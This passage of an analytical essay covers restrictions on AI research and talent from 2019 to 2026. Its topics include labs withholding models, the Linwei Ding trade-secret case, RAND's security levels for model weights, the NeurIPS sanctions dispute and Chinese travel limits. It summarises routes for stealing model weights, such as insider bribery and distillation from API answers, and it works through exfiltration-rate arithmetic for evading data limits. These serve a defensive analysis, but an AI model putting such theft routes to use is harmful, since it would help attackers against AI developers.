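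In the editorial *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), who edits the *Science* family of journals, called for the programme to close. He argued that four years of investigation had produced very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets going to China. This argument has a gap, because screening that deterred theft would also leave few thefts to find.

A supporter of the restrictions could answer that slowing Chinese science was itself a benefit. CSIS, a Washington think tank, accepts that reducing Chinese access to American research may be desirable for security whatever its wider effects. On that view, the 6 per cent fall in citations that Aghion and colleagues found counts as a success for the policy. China also had more researchers exposed. About 146,000 of them worked with Americans in 2018, compared with 99,000 Americans who worked with Chinese colleagues.

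The 6 per cent loss Aghion found is a loss of published work that Americans could also have read and used. Chemistry, energy and materials science were among the fields hit hardest. Jia and colleagues found a loss of similar size among American life scientists. A policy that reduces output per researcher by about the same amount on both sides makes sense only if the knowledge it protects is unusually dangerous or valuable, and most of what these scientists wrote together was not.

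The case for screening is stronger where people can learn in a laboratory what they couldn't learn from a paper, as the scientists who returned to China from Los Alamos presumably did. In AI, companies increasingly hold this kind of knowledge, in unpublished training methods and model weights. The four teams counted papers, citations, grants and CVs, so they could not have detected the loss of a training method or a file of weights.

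## AI companies stop publishing and guard their staff and models, 2019–2025

American AI companies began withholding models and methods years before any government told them to. Between 2019 and 2025 they gave three reasons: strangers might misuse a powerful model, rivals might copy it, and foreign governments might steal it. Each reason calls for different restrictions. A company worried about misuse can publish its method and withhold only the model. One worried about rivals has to hide the method too, and one worried about spies has to start vetting its own staff.

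### GPT-2 and misuse

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. It first acted on this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue an opening sentence for several fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper on the method but released only a small version of the model, with 124 million weights. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

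OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between stages, the company and its outside partners looked for misuse and studied how well people and software could recognise machine-written text. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and suspected a publicity stunt. They had better reason to doubt that the delay would achieve much, since anyone could read the paper. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

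In 2020, OpenAI again described a model, GPT-3, in detail but kept the weights and sold access over the internet. It said that it needed the revenue, and that it could cut off a customer who abused the service but couldn't recall a model that people had downloaded. After that, it was hard for outsiders to tell whether a model was being withheld for safety or commercial reasons, because both favoured withholding it.

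### GPT-4 and competition

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report of about a hundred pages on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It also gave up the fundamental research exclusion for its methods by keeping them proprietary.

One passage in the report shows how OpenAI could announce a result without giving a rival much to use. Its researchers had predicted GPT-4's final error before training finished, by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

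L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the amount of computation used in training, and c is the error that no amount of training would remove. The exponent b is negative, so the error falls as computation grows. The prediction was accurate even though the small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. But OpenAI drew the graph with GPT-4's computation set to 1 and didn't give the constants, so readers couldn't work out how much computation GPT-4 had used.

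Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing of the two reasons, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic objected that outsiders couldn't judge where the model was likely to go wrong without knowing what had gone into it.

Google also began to restrict what it published. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. Google had stated in 2022 that its PaLM language model had 540 billion weights, but a year later it withheld the size of PaLM 2 in its report on that model.

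Two years later the Financial Times reported stricter rules at Google DeepMind, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher from the Financial Times article: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

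Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to some researchers, DeepMind also held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Neither would give a competitor a method to copy, so these decisions look more like attempts to protect Google's reputation and avoid a quarrel with OpenAI. These accounts all come from unnamed people, none of whom could say how many papers were never published. DeepMind continued to publish a great deal of other work.

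For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rough measure of the wider trend, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed the criteria and some of the companies they scored.

Some companies did let people download the weights of their models. Meta released Llama 2 this way in July 2023, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released two models in August 2025. None of these companies published everything needed to repeat its work.

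### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented theft from an AI company began in May 2022, when Linwei Ding started stealing from Google. Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States for a master's degree in 2010 and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he became a lawful permanent resident in 2021. So, like Ravi, the Indian engineer with a green card, he was no longer a foreign person under export law when the theft began.

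Ding took more than 2,000 pages about the computer systems on which Google trains and runs large AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that connects them. The department's list of stolen secrets did not include model weights.

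Prosecutors said that for about a year he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own Google Cloud account (Vumetric, *Chinese chap charged with stealing Google's AI datacenter secrets*, 2024).

In June 2022 the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he spent that winter in China meeting investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which he pitched to investors in Beijing on 24 November (The Wire China, 2026). In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

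Google discovered the older uploads only after that pitch. According to the indictment, Google noticed in early December that Ding had uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the copies. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

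Three days later, Google learned about the Beijing presentation, according to DIGITIMES's *Chinese ex-Google employee stole company's AI secrets*. Google's security staff then checked footage from the entrance to Ding's building. It showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December to make him appear to be at work, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Google then searched his network records and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him in March.

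A grand jury first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 the charges increased to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. A jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026, and the department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

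That description is out of date. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions in August 2026. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this. The prosecution had shown that Ding applied to a Chinese government talent plan and wrote that he wanted to help the country catch up in computing power. But he applied in late 2023, and the judge was considering what he intended when he took the files, between May 2022 and April 2023.

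Ding's seven convictions for theft stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, more than the standard range of up to six months. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network in October and that he is appealing. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, puts the number of sanctioned organisations at five.

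### RAND's routes and levels

Ding took documents, but the weights of a finished model are more immediately useful to a thief. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examines how to protect them. It is based largely on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing or threatening an employee, placing a spy among job applicants, breaking in with weapons, and questioning a model enough times to train an imitation on its answers.

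By then the weights of at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it online. When a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, Mistral blamed an employee of one of its customers.

RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) each describe the protection needed against a more capable attacker, and each includes everything below it.

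| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands on staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | regular training, and test attacks to find careless employees |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | background checks for everyone, and screening every six months for those with access to the weights |
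| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | monitoring, occasional integrity tests, and a ban on unauthorised phones near the network |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | supervised access to the weights for everyone, and personal protection for those handling sensitive material |

At SL3, even people with permission to use the weights wouldn't open the file directly. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, through a connection that limits how much data comes out, and letting at most 20 make copies. At SL4, those with direct access would come under something like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses to screen people who handle nuclear weapons. The company would also vet its investors, and its security team could veto product decisions.

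The limit on outgoing data works because weights are so large. RAND gives the example of an allowance of 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts. If the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, the time needed to copy it is

months = size ÷ (accounts × monthly allowance)

One thief would need 83 years, and 50 thieves working together would need 20 months. But a thief can often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the size to 250 gigabytes. RAND also warns that a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. That leaves about 62 gigabytes, which one thief could take in a little over five years and 50 thieves in about five weeks. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the file.

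The same limit would not stop someone like Ding, because two thousand pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, less than one per cent of one person's monthly allowance. Background checks might not have stopped him either, since he had no job in China when Google hired him. Colleagues can be a better safeguard, although one of Ding's colleagues was scanning his badge for him. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

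RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Since then, the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has begun to set detailed requirements for it. RAND's experts agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

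The ideas behind a model are harder to guard than its weights because engineers know them by memory. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's security levels to ideas. They note that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, so a stolen method can be worth as much as a large order of chips.

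Their main remedy is to divide people into compartments so that few know a whole method. They count casual conversations and conference talks among the major risks. They expect companies at the top two levels to limit researchers' travel and communication. A company that takes this advice has a security reason to stop publishing, even without a commercial one.

### Aschenbrenner's case for clearances

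Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the government to impose protection close to SL5. He had worked on AI safety at OpenAI until it dismissed him in April 2024. He said he had told the board that the company's defences against foreign theft were badly inadequate. OpenAI accused him of leaking information and denied dismissing him for raising security concerns. In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of discussions about its technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government.

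In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner extrapolated from recent progress to argue that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He argued that whoever had such models could run huge numbers of copies to build better ones, and that China would gain the same advantage if it stole the weights at that point. The methods needed protection sooner, he argued, because companies were already developing the ideas those models would depend on.

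He therefore called for data centres to be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, and for research to be done in rooms built for secret work. Staff would need security clearances and be constantly monitored, and government hackers would test the defences by trying to break in. He thought no company would take these measures alone, because it would fall behind its rivals, and expected the government to take over the most advanced work eventually. He accepted that security would slow research, but thought it better to work at 90 per cent of full speed and keep a lead than to have everything stolen.

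That comparison assumes that China would otherwise get everything and that security would stop it. Suppose instead that China obtains half of American advances within a useful time, through theft or its own research. If strict security reduced this to 40 per cent but slowed American work by a fifth, the advances that only Americans had would fall slightly, from 0.5 to 0.48 of the original total (0.8 × 0.6). If security slowed the work by only a tenth and reduced China's share to 20 per cent, they would rise to 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). Nobody has good figures for these quantities, but they matter more to the argument than whether spying happens, which hardly anyone disputes.

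Requiring clearances could slow the work a lot, because many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. Ravi and Lin could pass an SL3 background check, but neither could get a clearance. Aschenbrenner himself was born in Germany and would have needed American citizenship to get one.

Clearances also wouldn't block every way for a competitor to catch up. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best released reasoning model, whose methods OpenAI had kept secret. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Whether DeepSeek learned from a product OpenAI was selling or its engineers found comparable methods themselves, checks on OpenAI's staff would not have prevented it.

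In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a secret American project to build overwhelmingly powerful AI would invite Chinese sabotage. Gideon Futerman argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that describing AI as a race for national survival makes such a race more likely. Aschenbrenner thought a secure lead would give the United States time to make its models safe. It might, but securing that lead would also make it harder for outside researchers to check whether the models were safe.

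RAND's SL3 is easier to justify than Aschenbrenner's full programme, because it protects against disloyal employees and criminals without excluding people by citizenship. Security clearances make more sense if models become as dangerous, and as soon, as he expected.

### New rules inside OpenAI and Anthropic

By 2025 the leading companies had adopted some of these measures. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided staff into compartments, which employees called "tents". While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, only people admitted to the project could discuss it in shared office space. The company also kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection, put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms and blocked unapproved internet connections. According to the newspaper, DeepSeek's model had led OpenAI to speed up these changes. A year earlier,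 the newspaper had reported that OpenAI and Google were screening staff and recruits more closely because of warnings about Chinese espionage.

Such measures could limit what a thief like Ding can reach, but they also stop honest colleagues from helping one another, which is why J. Robert Oppenheimer had asked for free discussion inside Los Alamos. The measures apply to Ellen, the American citizen, as much as to Lin. A green card does not guarantee loyalty either. Mint reported that the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 over a hidden recording device was a Saudi citizen with a green card.

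Anthropic made its commitments public. In May 2025, it introduced a stricter internal standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model could help someone with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, and it was concerned that someone who stole the model's weights would remove the safeguards. It listed more than 100 security controls, including approval by a second person for sensitive actions and limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, much as RAND had suggested.

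The standard covered criminal gangs and most corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic had narrowed its wording on insiders about a week before the release. The standard therefore fell short of RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop disloyal employees.

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic also barred sales to any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't sell, including China. Until then, Chinese groups could buy access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic argued that Beijing could compel Chinese owners to share data or help its intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

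The rule depends on who owns the customer, not the nationality of its staff. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group can't use Claude even if all its staff are Singaporean, while Lin can use it at an American company in San Francisco. No government had required Anthropic to adopt the rule. It was harder to enforce than a ban on Chinese addresses, because Anthropic had to find out who ultimately owned each customer.

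A month later Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Claude, explained on his website why he had left Anthropic for Google DeepMind. (Another AI researcher whose name is spelled the same way in English moved from OpenAI to Tencent at about the same time.) He put about 40 per cent of his decision down to the company's statements about China, especially its description of the country as an "adversarial nation". He believed most of his colleagues would disagree with that description too. He wrote that his other reasons were more complicated and involved internal information he couldn't share.

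## Conferences, sanctions lists and travel limits, 2019–2026

Much AI research is published in journals and at conferences, where volunteers review papers before they appear. In 2019 and again in 2026, American organisers excluded some Chinese researchers from this process because they believed US law required it. Both times the exclusions went further than the law required, and the organisers backed down within days.

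### Huawei's reviewers, 2019

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, to the Entity List. Later that month the IEEE, the engineering society that J. A. Meyer had warned in 1977 about cryptography papers, told its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors. Huawei's engineers could still submit papers and attend conferences, but the IEEE worried that sending them other people's unpublished manuscripts might count as exporting technology to a listed company.

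The China Computer Federation (CCF), the main society of Chinese computer scientists, suspended its cooperation with the IEEE's communications society, and a professor at Peking University resigned from two IEEE editorial boards. The IEEE asked the Commerce Department what the rules required and lifted its ban on 2 June.

The export rules already covered this case. They treat a manuscript as published once its author has submitted it to editors or reviewers, at home or abroad, intending it to become public if accepted (15 CFR 734.7). With a few exceptions, such as some encryption software, an IEEE editor could therefore send a submitted paper to Huawei without a licence.

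### Five days in March 2026

The NeurIPS dispute concerned sanctions law, which is separate from export law and much stricter. On 23 March, the NeurIPS Foundation, the Californian non-profit that runs the conference, published its 2026 handbook. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned online analysis, reproduces the disputed passage. The foundation wrote that it could not accept papers from people representing "sanctioned institutions" because US law forbade it to provide them with services, including peer review, editing and publishing. It linked to a US government search tool for looking up institutions.

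According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the CCF responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, and by threatening to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. Many Chinese universities use that list to judge a researcher's work. On 26 March the Chinese Association of Automation made a similar call and threat, and the China Society of Image and Graphics also protested.

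The same day, a social media account affiliated with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of scientific societies, published an article that accused NeurIPS of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", as translated in The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

Researchers outside China also objected. Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois had served as an area chair, overseeing reviews for a batch of papers, every year since 2020. He declined to serve in 2026 and asked why NeurIPS was the only major machine-learning conference with such a rule. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reported that at least six people had publicly turned down the role because of the policy. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to any listed institution, refused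 to review. The organisers first replied that the rule reflected the foundation's legal obligations and that they were taking legal advice.

On Friday 27 March, CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It said it would instead support domestic conferences, or international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It also said papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 would not count as representative work when researchers applied for CAST projects. Yicai Global (2026) reported this at 11:06 that morning, when it was still Thursday in California, and WIRED dates the announcement to Thursday.

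NeurIPS apologised soon afterwards. In a statement on its *2026 Conference* page, the organisers blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. They said they had linked to a tool covering many more restrictions than they had to follow, and had never meant to exclude more people than the law required.

China does not appear to have forced the reversal, though it came only hours after CAST's announcement. The organisers had already gone back to their lawyers the day before, and a competent lawyer would have found the mistake without any boycott. But the protests probably determined how fast NeurIPS acted and how fully it apologised.

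### Three lists with different duties

The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the search tool belonged to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions. The tool searches the SDN list and several other Treasury lists with much lighter consequences. One names companies that the US government connects to China's military and surveillance industries. Americans may not trade those companies' shares, but they may still review papers by the companies' engineers.

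| List | Kept by | What it restricts | A paper from a listed organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury | almost all dealings, including payments and services | NeurIPS refuses it, though the law may allow review |
| Chinese military-industrial companies list | Treasury | buying and selling the companies' publicly traded securities | anyone may review and publish it |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | exports of goods, software and technology without a licence | anyone may review and publish it |

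Someone at NeurIPS, or its lawyers, had therefore treated every name in the search tool as if it were on the SDN list. This had a large effect because the less restrictive list includes Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

Accounts differ on whether the handbook's text contained the same error as its link. Global Times quotes the original as already naming the SDN list, and Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* describes it the same way. However, Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), published the day before the correction, described a rule against "sanctioned entities" in general. NeurIPS also said that it had both clarified the text and replaced the link. The original wording was therefore probably too broad as well.

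NeurIPS never named the companies it had meant to exclude, and press reports are unreliable on this point. WIRED wrote that OFAC's tool included the Entity List, but the tool covers only the Treasury's lists. Many Chinese AI companies are on both the Entity List and the Treasury's military-industrial list, so a reporter who found Megvii in the tool could easily have assumed that it included the Entity List.

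The corrected rule, on NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, excludes anyone on the SDN list and anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes "represents or is affiliated with" a listed person or organisation. Institutions in the Treasury's other categories may submit. The page wrongly places OFAC in the State Department rather than the Treasury.

Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had previously refused papers only from those on the SDN list, so the correction restored the old rule. His description of the list as one often used against militants and drug traffickers is accurate but understates the rule's relevance to science. The list includes about 873 Chinese entities, according to Yicai Global, and some Russian research institutes.

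The word "affiliated" may also exclude more people than the law does. OFAC ordinarily extends sanctions automatically to a company if listed parties own at least half of it. That test doesn't apply to a visiting student at a listed institute, who may also have written the paper somewhere else. But NeurIPS has reason to be cautious, because OFAC can fine an American organisation for dealing with a listed party even by accident.

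Sanctions law applies to American citizens and green-card holders wherever they are, and to everyone else while they are in the United States. The three colleagues in San Francisco, Ellen, Ravi and Lin, therefore all have the same duty not to do business with anyone on the SDN list. Lin's Chinese citizenship matters a great deal in export law but does not affect this duty.

### Is peer review a service?

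NeurIPS calls reviewing a listed institute's paper "strictly prohibited", but the law is less clear. Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Congress added an exemption for informational materials in 1988 and widened it in 1994. The president may not use the Act to restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of information in any format, including books, films, photographs and recordings, whether or not anyone pays for it. The exemption doesn't cover information that export law controls on certain grounds, such as preventing the spread of weapons.

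An American bookshop can therefore import a novel from Iran. But OFAC has long held that the exemption covers only works that already exist, not help with creating or substantially changing a work. A submitted paper is hard to classify under this rule because the manuscript already exists, but reviewers may tell its authors to run another experiment and revise it.

In 2003 OFAC told the IEEE that editing papers by authors in Iran was a service that needed a licence. It reversed this in April 2004, allowing the IEEE to review and copy-edit papers from embargoed countries. It remained unclear whether more substantial work, such as rewriting or co-writing a paper, was allowed. After publishers and authors sued, OFAC issued a general licence that December for a wider range of work with authors in Cuba, Iran and Sudan, though not with those countries' governments.

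These decisions concerned authors in embargoed countries, not organisations on the SDN list. But the exemption limits the president's powers under the whole Act, so there is a good argument that an American may review a listed institute's paper too. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, however, treats review as a legal grey area that no court has settled. It cites a 2024 settlement in which OFAC accepted that sanctioned people could speak at public conferences if no money changed hands and several other conditions were met.

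That analysis gives too little weight to the 2004 decision, which dealt directly with peer review. But a conference also charges registration fees, and a fee from a listed institute is the sort of payment the sanctions are meant to stop. NeurIPS could probably review and publish a paper from a listed institute but not sell its authors tickets, so it is understandable that lawyers preferred a simple refusal.

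Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the conference should at least say whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption. The organisers did not address this in their apology.

### The Russian paper

The narrower rule still has consequences. In April 2026 ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, rejected a paper it had accepted in January for an oral presentation, which only a small share of papers receive. Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* relies on a social media post for this, and no fuller account seems to exist. The paper described a model that turns images, text or measured points on an object's surface into code for an engineering design. Four of its five reviewers had scored it 8, and the fifth had scored it 6.

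According to the post, the organisers noticed that the authors had done the work at RAIRI, a state AI institute in Moscow that the United States had put on the SDN list in August 2024. ICLR, which is registered in the United States, sent the rejection on 18 April, days before the conference.

Authors submit to ICLR anonymously so that reviewers judge the work rather than the institution, and this institution's name reportedly appeared only in the preprint. Anonymity makes sanctions hard to apply early. Unless the organisers check affiliations separately before review begins, volunteers may spend months reviewing a paper that the conference then won't publish, and the foundation will already have provided the service it believes the law forbids.

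A Russian researcher quoted by Machine Heart said that several Russian teams had received similar refusals since NeurIPS 2025. Nobody organised a boycott for them. Russian institutions supply far fewer papers and reviewers than Chinese ones. A conference that accepted RAIRI's paper would also have been taking a legal risk, whereas the NeurIPS organisers could give in to the Chinese societies without defying the Treasury.

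### After the apology

CAST did not accept the apology. The Wire China reported in April that CAST still refused to count papers from NeurIPS 2026. It is unclear whether CAST has since changed its position, or whether the CCF and the automation association formally withdrew their boycott calls after NeurIPS corrected the rule.

CAST's refusal applies only to its own projects and evaluations, and CAST said that China's scientific societies could still judge the papers on their merits. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* seems to overstate the effect when it claims that the measure directly affects tenure and grants, because universities decide on tenure and much of the grant money comes from other bodies, such as the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The indirect effect could be larger, because young researchers in China who don't know how a promotion committee will regard a NeurIPS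 paper in a few years can submit to another conference instead.

According to the same analysis, a conference that receives fewer papers can adjust its acceptance rate, but it has no such remedy for a shortage of reviewers. NeurIPS 2025 had over 20,000 reviewers and more than 21,500 submissions, and organisers can't easily replace experienced volunteers. But the CCF asked its members to withhold papers as well as reviews. If a third of each had disappeared, the remaining reviewers would have had about as much work as before, so a boycott of reviewing alone would have done more harm to the review process. The bigger danger for NeurIPS was that it would lose many of the best papers from China and no longer be where researchers go to see the whole field.

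It isn't publicly known how many researchers in China submitted to NeurIPS 2026 or planned to attend. The deadline was in May, and in April one researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he still couldn't decide, partly because his co-authors worked in different countries and faced different risks. Once the accepted papers are out, counting affiliations will give a first answer, though a fall from 2025 would mean little unless compared with a similar conference that CAST did not penalise. The count would also have to separate authors working in China from Chinese-born authors abroad, whom the measures mostly don't affect.

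The dispute also helped those in China who wanted stronger conferences at home. A scientist involved in one domestic AI conference told The Wire China that national bodies, including CAST, approached the organisers of such conferences in the following weeks to discuss making them more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote online that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". He had a point about who writes the rules, since the foundation's board in 2025 had no members from mainland Chinese institutions, although the country's researchers now write a large share of the papers.

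### Sydney, Atlanta and Paris

NeurIPS scheduled its 2026 conference for Sydney, the main site, from 6 to 12 December, and for Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. The organisers don't seem to have published a reason for choosing these cities, so it is unclear whether American visa rules influenced the choice. In a post introducing the organising team, they call the two smaller sites an experiment (NeurIPS, 2026). When explaining how they would share out places, they mentioned the conference's size and their aim of "fair access" for people worldwide.

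NeurIPS had chosen Sydney before the dispute in March, so the dispute was not the reason for holding the conference in Australia. By 30 March, NeurIPS's *Future Meetings* page also listed two satellite meetings, without locations. That was only three days after the apology, so the organisers had probably planned the satellites before the dispute began.

Visas may still have played a part in the choice of Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. In 2025 NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City to its main conference in San Diego, citing growing attendance and visa difficulties. Roudi has never been to NeurIPS, partly because applying for an American visa takes an Iranian so long. Paris or Sydney might be easier for him. Atlanta could help people who already live in the United States and might have trouble getting back in if they left. If the visa in Lin's passport has expired, Lin can still fly to Atlanta,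 but a trip to Sydney could mean waiting abroad for an American consulate to issue a new one.

Roudi and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, told The Transmitter that they would favour moving conferences out of the United States. This would help with visas but not with sanctions. The foundation is Californian, so US sanctions apply to it in Sydney as they do in San Diego. Even if it re-registered in Switzerland, its American organisers and reviewers would still have to obey US law.

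### China's limits on its own researchers

China's government also restricts the movement of AI researchers, mostly its own citizens. It publishes much less about this than the US government does about visas and exports, so most of what is known comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

China's 2012 exit and entry law lets officials stop a citizen from leaving if they decide that the departure might harm national security. People who handle state secrets need approval to travel abroad. In 2020 China also added several kinds of AI to its list of controlled technology exports, including software that recommends content to users by analysing their data. A founder who takes such software to a foreign buyer may therefore need permission, much as an American company does with controlled code.

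At the end of February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Its unnamed sources said officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States might detain an executive to use in negotiations, as they believed it had done with Huawei's finance chief, whom Canada arrested at American request in 2018. Travel was not banned, but those who went were supposed to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned.

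Two weeks later The Information, an American technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. Again citing unnamed people, it said DeepSeek's parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, was holding their passports. DeepSeek had released R1's weights, so foreigners could already study the model, but a rival that hired DeepSeek's engineers would also learn which experiments had failed.

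The report doesn't establish who ordered the collection of passports. A company might do this because officials told it to, or because it was afraid of losing its engineers. The number of employees affected is also unknown, so the practice can't be assumed to be widespread at Chinese AI companies.

The best-known exit ban involved Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Its founders were Chinese, but it moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, according to Reuters. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with rules on exports, technology transfer and foreign investment. By late March, China had reportedly barred two Manus executives from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the deal. Reuters attributed this to other reports and did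 not confirm it.

If the reports are right, moving the company's headquarters gave its executives little protection once they were in China. The bar was connected to a business deal rather than a paper or a conference, so it is weak evidence of how officials treat ordinary scientists. A Chinese professor who wanted to present a paper in Sydney that December had the more ordinary problem of finding someone other than CAST to pay for the trip.

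## Access lists for the strongest models, April–September 2026

While Chinese officials were limiting where some AI researchers could travel, American companies began to limit who could use their best models. Until 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic usually sold new models to anyone with a credit card in a country where they did business. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it would give only to organisations it had chosen, because the model was unusually good at finding ways to break into software. OpenAI also had access lists, and by June the US government was involved in deciding who got onto one of them.

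### Identity checks at OpenAI

OpenAI had started by asking for identity documents. Developers' programs send requests to its models and receive the answers through a connection called an API. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that organisations would have to verify themselves before using certain future models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), someone from the organisation had to show a government identity document from a country where OpenAI offers its API, and each document could verify only one organisation.

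OpenAI presented the check as a way to ensure its models are used safely. The check also makes it harder to open many accounts and collect a model's answers to train a copy, which OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek of doing a few months earlier.

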